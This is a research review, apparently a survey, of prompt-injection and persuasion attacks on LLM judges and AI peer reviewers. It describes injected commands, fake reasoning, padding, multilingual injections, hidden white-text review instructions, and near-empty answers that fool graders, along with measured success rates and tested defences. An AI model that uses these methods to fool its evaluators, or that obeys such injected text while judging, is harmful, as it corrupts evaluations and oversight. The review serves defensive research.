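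| Fake completion | A made-up end to the judging task, so that the command seems to open a new one |
| Fake reasoning | A ready-made rationale for a high verdict |
| Combined | Several recipes together |

Two more of its 15 attacks contain no command. One submits an empty answer, and the other repeats the poor answer 128 times.

The remaining seven are the automated searches. Three use the judge's feedback, a fourth uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, and two more tune the text on an open model.

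*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) looked for universal phrases, which are single strings that raise the score of any text they accompany. Maloyan and Namiot report that Raina and colleagues found judges significantly easier to attack when the judges gave absolute scores than when they compared answers. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimiser to write the injected text. RobustJudge's fake-reasoning attack uses only a fixed template adapted from that work, so its results don't show how well the optimised original performs.

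### Fifteen attacks on translation judges

On machine translation, the combined attack ranked first against all four judges on every measure. Its ASR was 94.55% when the judges scored one answer at a time and 51.06% when they compared the poor answer with the reference.

The pointwise figure counts any rise in the quality-corrected score, however small. The pairwise figure is close to the 50% that the attack would get against a judge that always chose the first answer, so the attack may have disrupted some judges' choices without making them favor the attacker's answer. When Li and colleagues also ran the combined attack on translation with three widely used judge prompts, the pairwise ASR averaged only 20 to 27% across four small open judges. The gap is most likely due to a difference in the judge prompt, since the choice of prompt made a large difference to individual judges in the same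 experiment.

The more elaborate searches did not transfer better from one model to another. Of the seven searches, those that rewrote the whole answer using the judge's feedback did best, but in pairwise judging they transferred less well than the combined attack. Those that relied on a model's internals, or that searched word by word for an effective phrase, had a negative average iSDR for all four judges. This means that after Li and colleagues corrected for quality, the attacked answers scored lower on average than the originals.

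They conclude that an attack's fit with the judge's task and format matters more than the complexity of the search. This is plausible because every judge has learned to follow plain instructions, while a string tuned on one model may exploit a quirk that other models lack. A larger search budget might still change the result.

Maloyan and Namiot's 2025 tests only partly support this. When they moved attacks from one small open model to another, a plain command succeeded 62.6% of the time and text from an adaptive search 58.3%. When they moved them from the open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the search text succeeded 35.2% of the time and the plain command 28.7%.

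### Differences between tasks

Li and colleagues averaged pairwise results over three attacks and four judges for each kind of task.

| Task | Average pairwise ASR |
|---|---|
| Summarising code | 74.0% |
| Summarising news | 69.6% |
| Writing code | 61.7% |
| Translating code | 44.9% |
| Translating text | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and professional knowledge | 28.3 to 30.9% |

(A chart caption in the paper swaps the labels for summarising and writing code. The table follows the paper's text.)

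They attribute the pattern to the criteria. A judge of summaries weighs fluency, relevance and completeness, which are partly matters of taste, while an answer in mathematics is right or wrong. The test's design may also contribute, because an attack on a summary counts as successful whenever the judge rejects the dataset's reference summary, and some reference summaries may be short or clumsy enough for a judge to reject them even without an attack.

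ASR also varied widely between the judges included in these averages. On mathematics, the average pairwise ASR was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B, a larger gap than any between tasks in the table.

Maloyan and Namiot also found that an attack's success depended on the judge's task. A plain command succeeded 63.4% of the time when judges predicted which answer people would prefer, and 38.9% of the time when they reviewed code for quality and correctness. Code review was the most resistant task they tested, while summarising code was the most vulnerable in RobustJudge. The judge's ability to check the answer therefore seems to matter more than whether the answer is about code.

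### Differences between judges

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared ten judges under seven attacks. No family of models was consistently robust, including those trained specifically for judging and those trained to reason at length.

| Judge | Average ASR | Average iSDR |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose open models (group average) | 75.63% | 0.133 |
| Models trained for judging (group average) | 75.50% | 0.277 |
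| JudgeLM-7B | 76.67% | 0.246 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.26% | 0.170 |
| GPT-5 | 82.82% | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.10% | 0.256 |

Training models to judge made no difference to how often attacks succeeded, but the trained models' scores shifted about twice as much. GPT-4o had the smallest average shift of the ten judges, and attacks on it succeeded 71.26% of the time. The larger of the two JudgeLM models did better on both measures, but two models are too few to show that size was the reason. Success rates against JudgeLM-13B ranged from 26.67% to 95.83% depending on the attack, so a test with only one or two attacks could have made it look either safe or highly vulnerable.

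GPT-5 has the second-highest success rate in the table but the smallest average shift, about one point. If injected commands had regularly controlled its verdicts, its scores would have jumped to the top of the scale. That is roughly what happened to gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, under the context-ignoring attack, which succeeded on 99.72% of items. The average iSDR was 0.86, where a move from a score of 1 to 10 is 0.9. GPT-5's shift looks more like a slight influence on its scores, and noise in the quality measure could account for some of the "successes".

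### One flawed answer on a commercial service

Li and colleagues also tried their attacks on PAI-Judge, an evaluation service that Alibaba Cloud sells in a standard and a Plus version. Each version returns scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, along with an overall score. Alibaba doesn't disclose the underlying models, prompts or defences.

The experiment used a single flawed answer. Five of the hand-written recipes and an off-the-shelf search attack barely changed its scores. The team then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revise the answer repeatedly, guided by the scores the service returned, while keeping the original errors, but this did not reliably raise the scores either. Finally, they attached repetitive, irrelevant text of varying length to the revised answer.

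The scores then varied widely with input length. On the standard version, the overall score ranged from about 4 to about 8. On the Plus version, the average of the five scores was close to 9 at about 610 characters. Its overall score fell to about 1 at 1,005 characters and again at 1,585, and was about 8 at 2,000.

Li and colleagues present this as a case study and claim no success rate. It shows that the service could give a high mark to an answer with known errors, and an attacker who can see the scores can try different lengths until one works. However, the addition that made the difference was meaningless padding, not a command. They did not report how the same padding affects an ordinary answer's score, so the service may simply be erratic with long, repetitive input.

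### The same command from two entry points

A command in the candidate is less likely to work because the judge's real instructions are still in the prompt. To measure this effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran four attacks on five judges and four tasks, both through the candidate and through the system prompt. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

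| Attack | Through the candidate | Through the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 42.3% | 58.7% |
| String of rare words, then a command | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Command blended into relevant-looking text | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Text from an adaptive search | 53.2% | 68.5% |

Maloyan and Namiot took the rare words from the winning entry in the Kaggle contest they studied. They suggest that such words overload the model and make it easier to redirect, but in their tests the words lowered the attack's success rate on every judge. The contest rewarded essays that made judges disagree, so a trick that worked on only some judges could win without being a strong attack.

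A plain command succeeded 57.5 to 66.7% of the time against three small open models, compared with 32.4% against GPT-4 and 29.8% against Claude 3 Opus. The paper's statistics are less precise than they look. It bases each of these rates on 200 trials, but some of its other rates, such as 48.7%, do not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 200, and its confidence intervals are only a little over half as wide as 200 trials would normally give. The success rates for individual judges also average higher than the candidate column in the table, so they may include attacks through the system prompt. The large gap between the small open models and the two commercial ones is probably real, but differences of a few points between attacks may not be. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) repeats the adaptive-search figures unchanged, so it doesn't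 independently confirm them.

### Judges of search results

Website owners have long stuffed pages with popular search terms to make search engines rank them higher. In 2024, Alaofi and colleagues found that inserting a query or its keywords into a random passage sometimes led GPT-4 to label the passage relevant.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tried the same idea on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which scored passages from 0 to 3. It rarely worked. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the random or scrambled passages with an inserted query or keywords, and Llama to at most about 3%.

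The reverse approach was far more effective. Tamber and Lin inserted a random, unrelated sentence at the start of passages that answered the query. GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of them a perfect 3 and 97.9% at least a 2. An advertiser or propagandist could use such a passage to carry a message into search results. A 2 may not be a mistake, because the passage still answers the query. A perfect score is harder to justify, and adding a second unrelated sentence did not reduce the share of perfect scores.

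In July 2026, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues tested injected commands in eight languages on two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B (*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*). The passages came from a standard collection that people had already labelled for relevance. The table shows how often each judge rated passages as more relevant than the human labels did.

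| Added to the passage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 26% |
| Command in English | 69% | 54% |
| Command in Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Command in Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Command in Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Command in Swahili | 18% | 35% |
| The query itself, in any of the eight languages | 25 to 31% | 30 to 38% |

In Vo and colleagues' figures, injected commands in Irish, Swahili and Thai left GPT-OSS-20B's error rate at or below the 22% it had without an attack, which contradicts their statement that injections raised the error rate in every language. Elsewhere the paper gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%, and against those only Swahili commands failed to raise the error rate. Qwen3-32B followed commands in more languages, and Russian commands worked better on it than English ones. An operator who blocks a list of suspicious English phrases would miss all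 of these commands except the English ones.

Inserting the query had a smaller effect than the best commands, but it worked in all eight languages on both judges. It failed in Tamber and Lin's tests, perhaps because their passages were random or scrambled, while those in the collection probably already had some connection with the query.

### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

In peer review, the candidate is a manuscript, and some reviewers now use a language model to write all or part of their report. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to such models in arXiv preprints, using white text or tiny type that a person would overlook.

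Lin searched for typical wording and found 18 of these papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three included an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers. The true number is probably higher, because an author can hide an instruction in the version under review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

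Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would make the model do something odd that exposes the reviewer, whereas all these instructions favoured the author. The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected this defence, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. They compared such authors to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

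### Measured effects on AI reviewers

The instructions in those papers may have had little effect at the time. In a small preliminary test, *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one of them to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each version five times. GPT-4o still included negative points despite the request to leave them out. The request for a positive review made no clear difference, because GPT-4o praised the papers even without it. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism.

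Later tests found much larger effects on some models. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction at the top. The team hid the instruction with an altered font that displays harmless text to a person while software extracts the instruction. They then looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The ranges below cover papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025.

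| Model (version tested) | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 74 to 79% | 63 to 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 73 to 74% | 63 to 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) | 36 to 78% | 25 to 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 26 to 96% | 26 to 94% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 10 to 20% | 7 to 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 9 to 13% | 0 to 8% |
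| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 7 to 13% | 0 to 5% |

Newer models are not necessarily harder to manipulate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was released almost a year earlier. GPT-5.4's low figures are consistent with the small shifts RobustJudge found for GPT-5, although the two studies' success rates for the GPT-5 family look contradictory.

The test's design somewhat exaggerates the gap between models. GPT-5.4 marks harshly and originally gave at least 88% of the papers less than 8, while Gemini 3 Flash gave 13 to 44% of them less than 8, so Gemini's low-scoring papers were probably closer to 8 to begin with. The ICLR scale has no 7, so a paper with a 6 has to rise only one step to reach an 8. The test also had no control with harmless hidden text, so some of the rises of around 10% may be ordinary variation between runs. Neither problem is likely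 to explain a gap as wide as 7 to 13% against 73 to 74%.

In a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash on the ICLR 2023 papers, the most strongly worded instruction controlled almost every outcome, and weaker versions had much less effect. Moving the instruction to the end of the paper raised scores in 91% of cases. Repeating it up to nine times brought no consistent benefit.

These attacks all used fixed text. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also refined their instructions against a simulated reviewer, and report that both the fixed and the refined versions often got full marks from leading models of the time. *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) found that injected instructions had mixed effects on complete AI review systems, which prompt a model in several steps. The paper's own system had the smallest average change in score, but the changes varied widely between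 papers, with a standard deviation of about two points, so a conference that has to decide on each paper separately can't rely on the average.

ICML's 2026 organisers hid their own instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method behind such traps makes a model include a rare phrase or citation in its review, and that in tests the citation version appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews. Lin quotes this figure as a success rate for hidden instructions in general, but it measures compliance with a harmless request, which models are unlikely to refuse, and getting a model to raise a score is harder.

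The traps worked on real reviewers. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, ICML's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), announced that they had rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who broke the rules. Hidden text in a paper therefore does reach the models that reviewers use, and those models often act on it. Banning language models doesn't prevent this, since 22.5% of the reviewers whom ICML had forbidden to use one admitted doing so in an anonymous survey after the conference (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

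Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation has changed official acceptance decisions. A hidden instruction can influence only reviewers who give the paper to a language model, and whoever makes the final decision also considers the other reviews and uses their own judgement.

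## Persuasive claims and imitation reasoning

The student who answered 1987 can also try to raise his mark without telling the grader what to do. He might add that a historian has checked the answer, or that the grader passed a similar one last week. Neither claim is evidence of when the Berlin Wall fell. He could also leave out the answer and submit only a heading that promises a solution. Each of these attacks works if the model gives credit for worthless text.

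### Seven kinds of persuasion

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive text changes the scores that LLM judges give to mathematics solutions, where tone should not matter. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to college mathematics, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen judges, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025, scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive text.

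The team tested seven techniques based on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into appeals to logic, emotion and character. The table covers four judges (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on six benchmarks, giving 24 cases for each technique. The last column, calculated from the paper's score tables, includes cases where the score fell.

| Technique | What the added text does | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
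|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Points to the author's effort and asks for fairness in return | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Claims that a logical model would naturally agree | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's insight | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
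| Majority | Claims that nearly everyone agrees | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship and admits to flaws | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases in which persuasion worked, which makes every technique look useful to an attacker. Over all 24 cases, two of the seven techniques, appeals to pity and popularity, lowered the scores. Pity may have failed because the added text concedes that the solution has faults, and a judge that lowers its mark in response is arguably behaving well. The two failures also serve as a rough control, since both appeals should have raised scores if any extra text did.

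The changes are small. The largest for these four judges came from a consistency claim, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on competition problems from the AMC benchmark by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Over all 24 cases, consistency added roughly a tenth of a point. GPT-4o's score rose in only 14 of its 42 cases and fell slightly on average. An attacker would choose the techniques that work, but even consistency and reciprocity raised GPT-4o's scores by less than 2% on average. The paper's tables give no margins of error, so some changes of that size may be due to chance.

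The flawed solutions scored well even without persuasion. They averaged 2.58 to 3.29 with GPT-4o and 3.88 to 4.40 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt lists clarity and completeness as criteria alongside correctness, so a clear but wrong solution may deserve some credit. The results therefore show how far persuasion moved a score, but not how many wrong solutions it raised above a pass mark. The test has no correct solutions by design, so it also can't distinguish lower discriminability (d') from greater leniency.

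A few of the added consistency and identity sentences come close to injected instructions because they state which verdict the author expects. Another tester might classify them as commands.

### Comparisons, combinations and larger judges

Small changes in score matter most when a judge compares answers. Hwang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B compare two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders, with persuasion added to only one solution. That solution won 36% of the comparisons without persuasion, 40.5 to 42% with five of the techniques, and 35.5% with appeals to pity. The other solution won 41% without persuasion and 39 to 42% against those five techniques, so most of the extra wins came from ties. These results suggest that persuasion can turn a tie into a win but seldom changes the result when the judge already prefers the other answer. With only 100 problems, the gain of 4.5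 to 6 points may be partly due to chance.

Combining techniques had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 7.8% on average, compared with 2.4% for consistency alone and 1.5% for identity alone. Each of the ten best pairs raised the model's scores on all six benchmarks.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not significantly safer. Their figures for the Qwen2.5 family show no steady trend. Consistency raised scores by 8.5% on the model with 3 billion parameters, 7.9% with 7 billion, 2.4% with 14 billion and 4.0% with 72 billion. The worst failure, though, came from a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When an added sentence claimed expert approval, its average score on 40 competition problems rose from 3.07 to 4.69, but its scores on the other benchmarks rose by no more than 5.2%.

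The team also tried two changes to the judge's prompt. A warning to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but did not help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive claims appeared in the explanation. They tested only one judge on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B on MATH, where no technique had raised the average score by more than 1.8%. With so little bias to remove, the test can't show much about whether a warning works.

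### Endorsements from experts and the crowd

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, measured much larger effects. They tested whether reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, make better judges. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same family, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was derived from. GPT-4o was the fifth judge.

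Four of their datasets contain pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Four more contain factual questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, with ten options each. The team added either a false claim that most people favoured a wrong answer or a statement that gave the wrong answer expert authority. Majority claims reduced accuracy the most on the preference datasets, and expert claims did so on the factual ones. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over four datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

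| Judge | Reasoning model? | Majority claim, preference data | Expert claim, factual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 7.3 points | 6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.5 points | 22.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 20.5 points | 11.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 36.5 points | 13.8 points |
| R1-70B | Yes | 27.8 points | 19.8 points |

Wang, Lou and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims, but in both families the reasoning model lost less accuracy than the standard model. Against expert claims, R1 did better than V3, while R1-70B did worse than Llama. GPT-4o, a standard model, was more robust than either reasoning model. Small differences in the table mean little, because R1-70B's accuracy on mathematics with no added claim was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another.

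These effects may be so much larger than those Hwang and colleagues found partly because of where the claim appears. In the examples Wang, Lou and colleagues print, the endorsement is on its own line after the answer options, where a student who controls only his own answer can't write. The judge may take it for information from whoever set the question. When Hwang and colleagues put majority claims inside the candidate answer, GPT-4o's scores fell on all six benchmarks. The form of judging also matters, because a slight influence can reverse a close choice between two responses while barely changing a score.

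### Phrases that imitate deliberation

Wang, Lou and colleagues also found that judges react to text that makes no claim. The DeepSeek judges tended to prefer the second of two responses. The team suspected that models trained on long chains of reasoning treat earlier text as intermediate reasoning and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they placed a short phrase of hesitation, of the kind people use when thinking aloud, between the two responses. This strengthened the preference for the second one. They named the effect superficial reflection bias.

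The team describes this as a weakness of reasoning models, but the underlying preference for the second response was stronger in DeepSeek-V3, a standard model. Before the team added any phrase, V3 chose the better response 55% of the time when it came first and 89% when it came second, averaged over the four preference datasets. For R1, the figures were 70% and 81%. The team suggests that the DeepSeek models share some training data, which would explain the bias better than reasoning does.

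An author could begin a response with such a phrase, but this evidence suggests it would help only if the response came second.

*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work with a benchmark called THEATER. The researchers tested ten reasoning models and seven standard ones from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. The newest were the GPT-5 models of August 2025. They used 100 items from each of the same eight datasets and reduced the factual questions to two options. The added text took six forms.

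| Added text | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Between the options | Words of hesitation |
| Announced thought | Between the options | A statement that the writer is thinking |
| Second thoughts | Between the options | A sign of reconsideration |
| Shallow reasoning | After both options | A bare appeal to experts or common knowledge |
| Deep reasoning | After both options | Several steps of weak argument |
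| Fake reflection | After both options | An invented change of mind |

The first three forms do not explicitly support either option, but the wrong option always came second in those tests. On the preference datasets, such cues lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points in the worst cases. The accuracy of the reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65%. On the factual datasets, accuracy typically fell by 2 to 9 points.

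The other three forms argue for the wrong option, and shallow reasoning did the most harm. On the preference datasets, reasoning models kept only 40% of their original verdicts after reading it, compared with 60% after fake reflection. Despite its name, shallow reasoning contained hardly any reasoning and closely resembled the expert and majority claims in the earlier study. All three forms appeared outside the options, where a content author normally can't write.

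### How strong the THEATER evidence is

Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that standard models are generally more robust than reasoning models. They rely partly on the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the text is added. This rate was about 10% higher for standard models when the team used the three short cues.

Random variation can lower the robustness rate even when the cue has no effect. The team ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to each reply, so a judge may change its verdict between two identical runs. In a pilot test on history questions, R1-70B had a robustness rate of only 74% with a cue, yet its accuracy rose from 57% to 60%. Some of those changed verdicts probably had nothing to do with the cue. Running the unaltered questions twice would show how often verdicts change by chance.

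The changes in accuracy were less consistent. In the same pilot, o1-mini fell from 77% to 67% and o1 from 89% to 83%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 77% to 81%. Of the standard models, GPT-4o fell by one percentage point and DeepSeek-V3 rose by three. With 100 questions per model, most of these changes could be due to chance.

The team also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, wrote before their verdicts, and argues that short cues make a judge express less doubt and more confidence. The printed examples support this only weakly. In two of the three, the judge still reaches the right answer after the cue, and in the third it switches to the first response, although the cue should favour the second. The examples of judges copying a cue are more convincing. After an appeal to experts, R1 repeats in its reasoning that many experts prefer the answer,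 and then finds reasons to agree with them.

### Nearly empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the answer from the candidate. They got the idea from the failed training run described earlier, in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding the opening words of a solution.

The team then deliberately tested ten nearly empty texts. Four consist of a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six introduce a solution or a line of reasoning without providing it, and they include a one-word heading in four languages. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one of these texts, and has to return "yes" or "no". The prompt for general-purpose models tells it to return "no" if the solution is unclear or incomplete. Every "yes" is an error, because none of the texts contains an answer.

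Zhao and colleagues ran the test on more than 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two on a wider range of subjects. The table shows how often judges accepted these texts.

| Judge | Average | Worst text on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained for judging) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
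| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained for judging) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained for judging) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

These errors are far more serious than a gain of a tenth of a point, because each one passes a worthless submission. The judges made them even with the reference answer in the prompt. A reference answer had greatly reduced GPT-4's mistakes in the small test by Zheng and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will check whether the candidate contains an answer.

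The averages don't show how much results differ between benchmarks. A judge that passes this test on one benchmark may fail it on another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o1 accepted 17.6% of the nearly empty texts and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7%. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, o1 accepted 0.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 28.2%.

Model size had an uneven effect here too. In the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance was lowest for the 0.5B model, but that model was useless as a judge because its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's barely more often than chance. Acceptance rose at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, consistency claims also had less effect on the 14B model than on the 72B model. This pattern may be peculiar to Qwen2.5, so it is weak grounds for choosing a medium-sized judge from another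 family.

### Removing the question or asking for reasoning

Zhao and colleagues sharply reduced the errors by leaving the question out of the prompt, so the judge had only the candidate and the reference answer to compare. They also tested having the judge reason before each of five verdicts and taking the majority verdict. The table gives the average acceptance rate for nearly empty texts.

| Judge and benchmark | Standard prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and five votes |
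|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |

One possible explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself, matches its own result to the reference and returns "yes", even though the candidate answer contains none. Removing the question would then help because the judge would have nothing to solve. Asking for reasoning would make the mistake more likely on easy problems, which fits the results on GSM8K. But this explanation doesn't account for Claude's higher error rate on the hardest problems.

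Removing the question is easy and suits a grader that compares short final answers. The history teacher could use it, because 1987 and 1989 are different years whatever the question was. It is less suitable for open-ended answers, which a judge often can't interpret without the question. Even without the question, the 72B model accepted half of the empty texts on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question for mathematics and urge caution elsewhere.

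Taking five votes can't remove an error that the model makes almost every time. If each vote is wrong more often than right, the majority will usually be wrong more often than a single vote.

### Training a judge to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was further training. They started with 160,000 graded answers from earlier work, then took 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions step by step. From each solution they kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They used the combined data to train two judges, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. None of the ten test texts appeared in the added examples.

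The 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the nearly empty texts on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32B judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. The 7B judge was also better at ordinary judging than the model it started from, with 94.5% accuracy compared with 89.1% on VerifyBench, a public test of judges that use reference answers.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which has the same 7B base but was trained on only the original 160,000 answers, already had an average acceptance rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained base model. The 20,000 new examples mainly helped with the worst cases, reducing the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

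Training a model to judge doesn't always work this well, since General-Verifier accepted one of the texts 87% of the time on AIME. The remedy was also tested only on texts that resemble the openings the team trained its judges to reject, and none of these texts contains a wrong answer. The results don't show how the judges would handle a complete but wrong solution that claims expert approval, or an attacker who searches for new texts that they accept.

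### Warnings, worked examples and self-checks

Most operators can't retrain a judge, but they can change its prompt. Wang, Lou and colleagues tried three additions. The first was a specialised system prompt that warns the judge not to be swayed by popular opinion, claims of authority, the order of the options or irrelevant details. The second was a general instruction to reflect on possible bias and correct it. The third was a set of five worked examples for each bias, in which a judge ignores the misleading text.

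They tested these on Truthy-DPO, a preference dataset, and on the chemistry questions. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy under attack and how many percentage points each remedy added or removed.

| | Majority claim, preference | Majority claim, chemistry | Expert claim, preference | Expert claim, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a remedy | 47% | 50% | 64% | 39% |
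| Specialised system prompt | +19 | −2 | +2 | +14 |
| Self-reflection | +10 | +8 | +1 | +16 |
| Worked examples | +27 | +4 | +14 | +12 |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 19%, 16% and 27% for the three remedies. These are the best results in each row, and they come from different attacks and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Self-reflection never lowered the average in these four tests, but it barely helped against expert claims on preference data. The averages also hide failures by individual judges. Under majority claims on chemistry, the specialised prompt lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy from 43% to 31%, and the worked examples lowered GPT-4o's from 43% to 30%.

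The largest gains have a more basic problem. Resisting a false claim should at most restore a judge's original accuracy, but on preference data under majority claims, worked examples raised accuracy to 74%, when the same judges had averaged only 64% with no attack. In these tests the crowd and the expert always support a wrong answer, and so do the endorsements in the worked examples printed in the paper. With two options, a judge could therefore do very well by rejecting whichever response had an endorsement. A fair test would also attach true endorsements to good responses and check whether the judge still accepts those responses.

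None of the three remedies reduced position bias much, and the worked examples made it slightly worse. Wang, Lou and colleagues didn't test the remedies on phrases of hesitation. In THEATER, Wang, Tang and colleagues tested a specialised prompt and a self-reflection prompt against such phrases on the same two datasets. Both standard and reasoning models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on chemistry when they faced short cues.

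On Truthy-DPO, the remedies mostly failed or did harm. Self-reflection sometimes lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 8 points, according to the paper's summary. The size of the losses is uncertain because the paper gives the worst loss for standard models as 4 points in one passage and 12 in another. It makes sense that accuracy fell, since a judge that doubts its answer to a chemistry question can check the chemistry, but one that reconsiders which of two responses people would prefer may only replace one impression with another.

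### Reasoning as a protection

Reasoning helps most when it lets the judge work out the answer. Without an attack, DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the mathematics and chemistry questions correctly in the expert-claim tests. False expert claims lowered its accuracy by 3 points on mathematics and 13 on chemistry, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 27 and 31. On history and psychology, where long reasoning is less useful, the two models lost almost the same amount, with R1 dropping 17 and 12 points and V3 dropping 18 and 12.

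The THEATER results fit this pattern, as reasoning models resisted fake arguments better than standard models on factual questions but worse on preference data. Wang, Tang and colleagues propose that more thinking makes a judge less robust, but this doesn't hold for every reasoning model. GPT-5 was among the most accurate and robust judges they tested, as was Qwen2.5-72B, a standard model from 2024. Their comparison also includes four small R1 models that DeepSeek made by training other companies' models on R1's output, and weaknesses in those may not carry over to GPT-5.

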